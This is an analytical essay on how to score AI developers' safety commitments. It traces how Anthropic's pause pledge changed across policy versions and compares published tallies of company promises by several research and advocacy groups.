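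The interval is harder to interpret when the scorer has checked every commitment and not just a sample. Apart from disputed codes, there is no uncertainty about how many of these 19 promises the developer kept. The interval describes how reliable the developer is in general, assuming these promises came from the same habits and pressures as its future ones. So it matters to a policymaker deciding whether to trust the next pledge, but hardly at all to a journalist reporting what happened last year.

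For the same reason, the overlap between 41–81% and 71–97% doesn't mean that the gap between the two texts could be chance. Both scores describe the same conduct, and they differ only because of five commitments that the scorer can name, three reworded and two deleted. A significance test on those five would add nothing, because a commitment that was only loosened can't be kept under the old wording and broken under the new.

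The intervals in the table are probably too narrow, because the formula treats each promise as a separate test, when one decision often affects several promises. A company that skips an evaluation may also miss the deadline for reporting its results and the board meeting scheduled to discuss them, which would count as three breaches. Grouping commitments that depend on the same decision, and calculating the interval from the number of groups, gives a more realistic range. If the 19 original commitments depended on only 10 separate decisions, and the developer kept its word on six of them, the interval would widen to 31–83%.

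## Anthropic's pause commitment scored under each choice of text

Anthropic's promise to stop scaling when its safeguards fall behind is harder to score than the invented cases because outsiders can't see most of the facts needed to score it, though they can read every version of the promise. Anthropic made the promise in 2023, narrowed it in 2024 and withdrew most of it in 2026.

### The wording from 2023 to 2026

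In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant AI Safety Level. Scaling meant any broad increase in a model's abilities, whether from more computing power or better algorithms.

Under the policy, Anthropic would design warning tests to trigger somewhat before a model became dangerous. If a test triggered and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic could activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write better tests, update the policy and resume. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. Anthropic also promised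 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic could use rivals' behaviour as an excuse not to pause in almost no circumstances. It would ignore other companies' language models when judging how much risk its own added. It described substantially loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

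In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", but only for models at least as capable as one that already needed that standard. Under the 2023 rule, Anthropic would pause a training run when a warning test triggered and do its analysis during the pause. Under the 2024 rule, Anthropic first had to determine that some model needed ASL-3 security, so the first model to reach that level could finish training before Anthropic had another model to compare it with.

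Version 2.0 also let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve interim measures that gave the same assurance as ASL-3 but were quicker to set up, such as storing a model's weights on an isolated network. Under a new footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. It kept all these passages in version 2.2, of May 2025.

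In version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic moved what was left of the pause commitment to an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Under the July 2026 wording, Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic will also delay if all competitors with such models can show that they are safe and Anthropic can't yet match them.

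A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic would not have to delay anything just because a model could replace the world's leading bioweapons specialists.

Two later edits affect the clause. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. In version 3.4, it specified that the research threshold isn't met if overall AI progress is constant or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace isn't a strong reason to expect runaway acceleration. But the edit also makes the delay harder to trigger, because the delay depends on this threshold. Anthropic doesn't mention this effect in the changelog.

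### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of a broken promise

Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this hasn't happened yet but says "it looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

Williams and Freund largely accept this argument. They see three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote about rivals, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

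Under version 2.2, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Under version 3.0, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. In theory both rules could lead to the same safeguards, but in practice Anthropic now needs a reason to strengthen its safeguards, whereas before it needed a reason to relax them.

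Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and they doubt that a published report admitting to high risk would get the same reaction. They also say it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

Critics such as Habryka and thezvi go further and say that Anthropic broke its word. Much of their evidence is about what employees said in private, but there is also written evidence. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP" and said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy. In version 1.0 of the policy, it also expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety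 level or adjusting a test. A reader in 2023 had little reason to expect that Anthropic would drop the pause.

The footnote about rivals weakens the charge for anyone who read the policy after October 2024. But Anthropic introduced that version as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and readers had to find the footnote to learn about the exception.

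The critics are right that Anthropic withdrew a promise it had advertised as firm. It broke the promise only if it did something the old wording ruled out.

### Did Anthropic announce the changes?

Anthropic announced the larger change more clearly than the smaller one. In its changelog for version 2.0, the company said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The changelog has eleven headings, but no entry covers interim measures, the new rule about comparable models or the footnote about rivals. Someone who relied on the changelog would have thought the pause was unchanged.

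In 2026, by contrast, Karnofsky called the move away from pausing the biggest change in version 3.0, as Williams and Freund report. Anyone following the debate would have known about it, but the formal record is thin. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The entry for version 3.0 describes a comprehensive rewrite and links to a post. Readers most needed a redline for that version, but as of May 2026 Anthropic's revision page lists one beside versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 and none beside 3.0.

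### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. Anthropic says the roadmap's goals are public ones against which it will grade its own progress, "not hard commitments." It will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't reach it. By April 2026 Anthropic had declared two goals achieved, having launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

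A Risk Report has to cover the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

These are useful duties, and Anthropic can fail some of them, for example by publishing a report late. But no finding in a Risk Report requires the company to stop. It can find that the risk is high, explain why it is going ahead, and still comply fully. The replacement therefore gives outsiders more information than the pause commitment did, but is less binding.

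### The score

For scoring, the commitment is a promise not to continue without the safeguards. It applies when a model reaches the relevant level, and Anthropic can keep it by having the safeguards ready or by stopping.

The last action in the table is the halt of August 2026. In a post on 31 August, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns from rewards.

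| Action | 2023 text | Text in force | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of Claude Opus 4, before its release in May 2025 | Cannot be determined: outsiders don't know whether a warning test triggered before the security was ready | Not triggered: no earlier model had needed ASL-3 security | Cannot be determined without the dates of the tests and the security upgrade |
| Release of Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, 22 May 2025 | Cannot be determined: the 2023 standard also covered theft by states | Kept, on Anthropic's account: the protections were in place at release | Cannot be determined without evidence about theft by states |
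| Release of Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Cannot be determined: the next level was ASL-4, and Anthropic never set out its warning tests in the policy | Not triggered at the next level: Anthropic found that the model hadn't crossed the AI research threshold | Cannot be determined without a result on ASL-4 warning signs |
| General release of the Mythos-class models, June 2026 | Cannot be determined: Anthropic had stopped using ASL-4 | Not triggered: Anthropic hadn't concluded that any model was highly capable | Cannot be determined without a result on ASL-4 warning signs |
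| Halt of some training environments, August 2026 | Cannot be determined: the halt may have been a pause that the text required, or only part of one | Not triggered: Anthropic was free to pause but didn't have to | Cannot be determined without test results for the models in training |

No cell is marked "breached". Scored against the text in force, Anthropic kept the promise the one time it came due, which gives 100%. That is very weak evidence, since the Wilson interval for one out of one runs from 21% to 100%. There is no score against the 2023 text, because the true figure could be anything from 0% to 100%. A tally that left out the undetermined cases would show only the 100%.

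The ASL-3 security standard changed before the release of Opus 4, though its name stayed the same. In version 1.0, it had to stop most non-state attackers and make theft expensive for states. By version 2.0, it no longer covered state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the standard again, this time for insiders. Saying that ASL-3 protections were in place is therefore a good answer to whether Anthropic kept its commitment under version 2.2, but it doesn't settle the question under version 1.0.

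Anthropic also applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 before it was sure that the model needed it. It said that models near a threshold take longer to assess and that acting early makes releases simpler. This caution probably made it less likely that the commitment would require a pause, but it also meant that nobody published a finding on whether the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic probably trained the Mythos-class models under version 2.2, which barred training them without ASL-3 security. It had adopted that security the previous May, so by the company's account the training complied. Anthropic later delayed general release to build stronger cyber safeguards. The 2023 text called for this kind of delay, but the delay is evidence of a kept promise only if the promise's conditions for a pause had been met and the safeguards were adequate when the delay ended.

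The August halt raises a similar problem, because training that continued elsewhere could have breached the 2023 text. If a warning test had triggered, that text would have required Anthropic to pause training of the model itself, not only training in the riskier environments. It would also have barred further training until Anthropic had defined the next level, and Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4. A scorer could therefore mark a breach without knowing anything about Anthropic's security, and the only missing evidence is the test result.

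The February revision scores "not shown" for pre-emptive weakening, because no known action clearly breached the old wording. Still, version 3.0 removed the lower AI research threshold, and the formal case on misalignment that it required, two weeks after Anthropic conceded that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed that threshold. But Karnofsky had been working towards the rewrite for about a year, and crossing the threshold wouldn't necessarily have forced a pause. The old text required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had, and the written case, which its sabotage report for Opus 4.6 partly supplied.

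### When the evidence disappears with the text

Cells are marked "cannot be determined" because each version of the promise depends on a particular finding that Anthropic produces, and Anthropic tends to stop producing that finding when it replaces that version.

| Text | Finding that a scorer needs | Does Anthropic still produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | Whether a preset warning test triggered, and when | No, it dropped preset tests in October 2024 |
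| Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Whether a model needs the safeguards for a given threshold | Partly, since Risk Reports still discuss some similar thresholds |
| Version 3.4 | Whether a model is highly capable, and how Anthropic's position and safeguards compare with its rivals' | Yes for the model, but it needn't routinely publish the comparison with rivals |

Anthropic had a sensible reason to drop the preset tests, which it thought could miss new risks or trigger too early. But without them, outsiders could no longer learn whether a model would have triggered the 2023 rule. A developer could exploit this by retiring a test along with the promise that depended on it, so that its record against the old text would show no breaches.

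Outsiders can recover some of the evidence by running the autonomy tasks in version 1.0's appendix on a released model. A model that succeeded at half of the tasks overall would have reached ASL-3. A pass would not prove a breach, because outsiders would be testing the finished model rather than the one in training, and because the 2023 text let Anthropic replace a test that proved too cautious. Anthropic replaced this one in version 2.0 after deciding that such abilities didn't warrant ASL-3.

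Anthropic's newer documents are a better source. A Risk Report must discuss whether Anthropic's models have crossed the thresholds in its industry-wide recommendations and, where relevant, whether its safeguards meet the matching standard. If a report says that a model could substitute for leading weapons specialists and that Anthropic's security falls short of the recommended level, Anthropic could still release the model without breaching version 3.4. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, for models that substantially help a state's weapons programme, and Anthropic expected that threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards. A scorer could therefore use the report to record at least a possible breach of version 2.2.

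Dropping the pause may even produce more of this evidence, because a developer has less reason to avoid a finding that no longer stops its work. The one example so far is Anthropic's statement to investors in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, nine months after it removed most of the consequences of meeting it. According to Williams and Freund, the new threshold is close to Anthropic's earlier definition of its upper AI research threshold. Under version 2.2, a model that reached the upper threshold needed, at a minimum, security against theft by states.

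The November finding was about future models, so the old duty would first apply to one of those. If Anthropic trains a model that meets the threshold without that level of security, a scorer could use Anthropic's own statements to record a breach of version 2.2. Under the July 2026 wording, Anthropic would have to delay in the same case only if it also had a significant lead, or if all its competitors with such models had strong safety measures that Anthropic didn't yet match.

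## What the published tallies of AI commitments score against

Several organisations publish scores of AI companies' promises, or lists of the ones they broke. A reader using one should check whether it covers conduct or only the quality of the wording, which version of the wording it uses, how it treats promises that a company weakens or removes, and whether someone could redo the score with the other version.

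### Promises made to a government

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight promises that the White House secured from 2023 onwards. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the pledge, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), Anthropic 24 (80%) and Apple four (13%). The abstract of the published version gives the average as 52%. The text of another version gives 53.3%, though the sixteen scores it lists average 52.5%.

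A joint pledge like this one mostly avoids the amendment problem, because no company can soften it alone. The original text and the text in force are the same, so one score is enough.

The White House changed the wording of the commitments between signings. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 made promises about models more powerful than the current industry frontier, while the eight that signed in September made promises about models more powerful than their own best. Only the September wording covers a new model that beats the company's previous one but not its rivals'. Wang and colleagues scored every company on its flagship model, which is a reasonable compromise, though a July signatory behind the frontier could argue that it had promised nothing about that model.

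The fixed text leaves out the promises that matter most for catastrophic risk. The White House pledge has no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and no duty to pause. Anthropic narrowed its pause commitment in October 2024, during the study period, but none of the 30 indicators covers pausing, so the 80% score doesn't reflect the change.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its commitment. It does not establish that the company broke its word. Eleven companies got zero for protecting model weights, but companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had never promised to publish proof. The study also sometimes gives companies the benefit of the doubt. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although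 encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Some companies also got credit for commitments that didn't apply to them. Eight of the sixteen make no audio or image models, yet all eight received full marks on the four indicators about watermarking and tracing such content. The researchers released all 480 scores with their reasons, so anyone can correct for this. Leaving out those 32 points lowers the overall average from 52.5% (252 of 480) to 49% (220 of 448).

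The published details also let readers check the reported averages. The text gives the average for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Of the two, only 17% is possible, since eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five satisfied more than two of the three indicators.

The individual scores are less certain than their yes-or-no format suggests. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480 (75.6%), which they call substantial agreement. But two people guessing at random would agree half the time when about half the answers are yes. If the first-round answers were split roughly like the final ones, agreement corrected for chance is about 0.5, below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. The researchers settled their disagreements by discussion. They name ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement, along with differences in how much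 detail companies publish.

### The same pledge, kept and broken

The pledge that companies signed at the Seoul summit in 2024 is also a fixed text, and two organisations have scored it differently. The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline of 10 February 2025. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every component, six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published a document by the deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, later listed Meta and xAI among twelve companies that had fulfilled their commitment to publish.

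The two results differ because the Midas Project asked whether a company had met every part of the pledge on time, while SaferAI asked only whether it had published a framework by the time of the study. xAI's February document was largely placeholders, and Gallagher notes that a more complete version came six months late. A tally therefore needs a fixed date for judging compliance, even when the text of the pledge has not changed.

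According to Gallagher, the companies also promised in Seoul to maintain and adhere to their own frameworks. The Seoul wording hasn't changed, but a company can change what it has to adhere to by amending its framework.

### Grades for the wording

SaferAI's study scores the content of companies' safety frameworks, not their conduct. The researchers gave each framework between 0% and 100% on 65 weighted criteria, such as whether it defines how much risk the company will accept. Anthropic's framework got the highest total, 34%, which means it contains roughly a third of what SaferAI looks for. A company would get the same score even if it ignored its framework completely. The researchers acknowledge this and give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results.

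Companies do lose marks when they weaken a promise. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, but in August it said only that it "may" notify them. It lost marks for escalation procedures and information sharing. Google DeepMind lost marks for monitoring when version 3.0 of its framework dropped a list of the evidence it would use after release, such as misuse incidents and continued testing. It also lost marks for risk tolerance, partly because the new version allows it to consider how little risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.

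But the totals hardly moved. SaferAI's July 2025 edition, covered in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), came out before either revision and also used 65 criteria. It gave xAI 18% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the later study gives them 16% and 20%. Meta's total fell from 22% to 21% over the same period although it published no new version, so a drop of one or two points could come from the scoring. Google DeepMind's total stayed the same even though Zhu coded 17 of its 33 commitments as loosened in that revision. Improvements elsewhere, such as adding manipulation as a risk, probably made up for the losses.

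SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy because version 3.0 came out after the assessment period. The 34% score therefore applies to a framework that Anthropic has since replaced. The researchers could apply the same criteria to any version, which would give a good before-and-after comparison of the wording but would not measure whether the company followed either version.

A footnote in the study describes a case that a grade for wording can't capture. xAI's February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, and in August it published a final framework without them. A scorer with only the August text would find no threshold that Grok 4 had crossed. xAI could fairly reply that the February document was a draft, so a careful scorer would report the case separately instead of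 counting it as a clear breach.

### When a grade rises after a promise disappears

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores companies on both their conduct and the wording of their commitments. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators. One area covers safety frameworks and uses SaferAI's indicators. The reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

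One would expect the grades for frameworks to fall. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gives the earlier grades for comparison:

| Developer | Frameworks grade, winter 2025 | Frameworks grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |

Of the four companies that the reviewers criticised for retreating, only Google DeepMind's grade fell. Anthropic dropped its pledge between the two editions, but its grade rose and its overall score barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.66 out of 4.3.

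The reviewers may have had good reasons. They credited Anthropic with detailed thresholds and outside reviews of its Risk Reports, which are real additions. But a single grade combines what a company added with what it removed, and nobody outside the panel can separate the two, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and lets reviewers choose their own weights. The institute publishes the evidence the reviewers saw, so another panel could grade it again, but nobody can recalculate the existing grades without the pause pledge.

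Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Such a panel is unlikely to have been lenient about the loss of a pause pledge, so the higher grade probably reflects how the index works more than the reviewers' sympathies.

The choice of what to measure can also reverse a ranking. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study, which covers only frameworks, but two grade steps lower overall in the Future of Life Institute's index.

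### Lists of failures

The Midas Project also keeps a log called Watchtower, which records companies' edits to their safety policies and apparent breaches of them. Gallagher sorts recent entries into cases where a company evaded, ignored or changed its rules. Watchtower comes closest of these sources to the two-text approach, because it records both edits and apparent breaches in one place.

Counting these entries as four violations would mix three different things. xAI breached its text in force when it released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's updated Deep Think are disputed cases under the text in force. Anthropic's version 3.0 weakened its text, but no breach has been established.

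Evidence can also arrive after an entry is first written. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, but a week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

A log of failures can't produce an adherence rate, because it leaves out the commitments that companies kept. Suppose one developer has broken two of the 40 commitments it has had to act on, and another has broken both of the two it has had to act on. Each has two entries in the log, but their adherence rates are 95% and 0%.

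*Artificial Guarantees*, a list by the campaign group ControlAI, has the same limitation. It pairs "What They Say" with "What They Do". One entry contrasts the claim that Anthropic will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities with its release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic said "raises the industry bar for intelligence". In effect, ControlAI holds companies to their earliest statement and counts later changes of position against them.

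Many of the statements on ControlAI's list aren't commitments. For example, it contrasts Dario Amodei's warning that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years with Anthropic's lobbying against enforcing safety standards in California. Somebody can believe the warning and still oppose a particular bill. The list is useful for finding statements to check, but a scorer should first remove the predictions and opinions.

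### What developers report about themselves

Companies have information that outsiders lack, so their own admissions are valuable, but these admissions usually cover only the text in force. Anthropic's review of its first year listed four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. Anthropic didn't publish a check of every commitment in that version, and many never came due, so subtracting those four from Zhu's count of 73 commitments wouldn't show that Anthropic kept 69 of them, or 95%.

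Admissions can also be partial. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its framework, but did not concede that they fell short.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had stronger compliance checks than most such policies. Staff could report non-compliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and an outside party would review compliance about once a year. But the review covered only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a report on a model's capabilities without judging whether the report was right.

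### No tally here uses both texts

None of these tallies scores a developer's conduct against both the original text and the text in force. Another tally may do so, but the overviews of related work in SaferAI's study and the Future of Life Institute's index don't describe one.

| Tally | What is scored | Text used | Effect of a weakened or removed promise | Could others rescore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
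| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of conduct | White House pledge | None, since no company can edit the pledge alone | Yes, all 480 scores are public |
| The Midas Project, Seoul tracker | Whether signatories met each part of the pledge | Seoul pledge, at the February 2025 deadline | Later edits don't change the grades | Only by grading the frameworks again |
| Watchtower, as Gallagher describes it | Apparent breaches and policy edits | Text in force for breaches, old and new text for edits | The log records the edit | Partly, but kept promises are missing |
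| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Quality of the wording | Latest version at the time of assessment | Marks can fall on the criteria affected | Yes for wording, no for conduct |
| Future of Life Institute | Conduct and wording together | Evidence up to 3 June 2026 | Each reviewer decides | Only with a new panel |
| ControlAI | Selected statements and actions | Earlier statement | Counts as an inconsistency | No, there is no full list of promises |
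| Developers' own reports | Shortfalls they disclose | Usually the text in force | Usually none | No, there is no full list of results |

The quickest way to build a two-text score would be to start from the Watchtower entries and use Zhu's public coding of revisions to see which promises had changed beforehand. Someone would then have to check the promises that nobody complained about, which would be slower.

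### Reading "company X kept 90% of its commitments"

The invented developer with 20 commitments could truthfully issue this headline, although it scored only 63% against the original text. These questions help a reader find out what such a number means:

1. **Is it about conduct?** A high grade for a well-written framework doesn't show that the company followed it.
2. **Which version, and on what date?** The answer should name the version that applied to each action. "The company's current policy" is a bad sign if the policy changed during the year.
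3. **How many promises did the company start with, and where are they now?** If the list had 20 in January and 14 in December, ask about the other six before looking at the percentage.
4. **How many came due?** If the headline means 18 of 20, but 10 of the 18 were never triggered, the rate is really eight of 10, or 80%.
5. **What happened when there was no evidence?** Wang and colleagues gave no credit without public proof. A company scoring itself might count the same gap as a success.
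6. **Which promises did it break?** A missed annual review and the release of a dangerous model can each account for the same 5%.
7. **Who chose the list, and who did the scoring?** If the company did either, look for a published list that an outsider could check.
8. **Has the method changed since the last figure?** In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell by 17 points to 41. That edition was the first to change its indicators, and it added four companies that scored between 14 and 32, so the fall doesn't show that the companies already in the index became less open.
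9. **Are the individual results public?** If they are, a reader who disagrees with the choice of text can recalculate the number. If not, ask the company for its result against the original wording.
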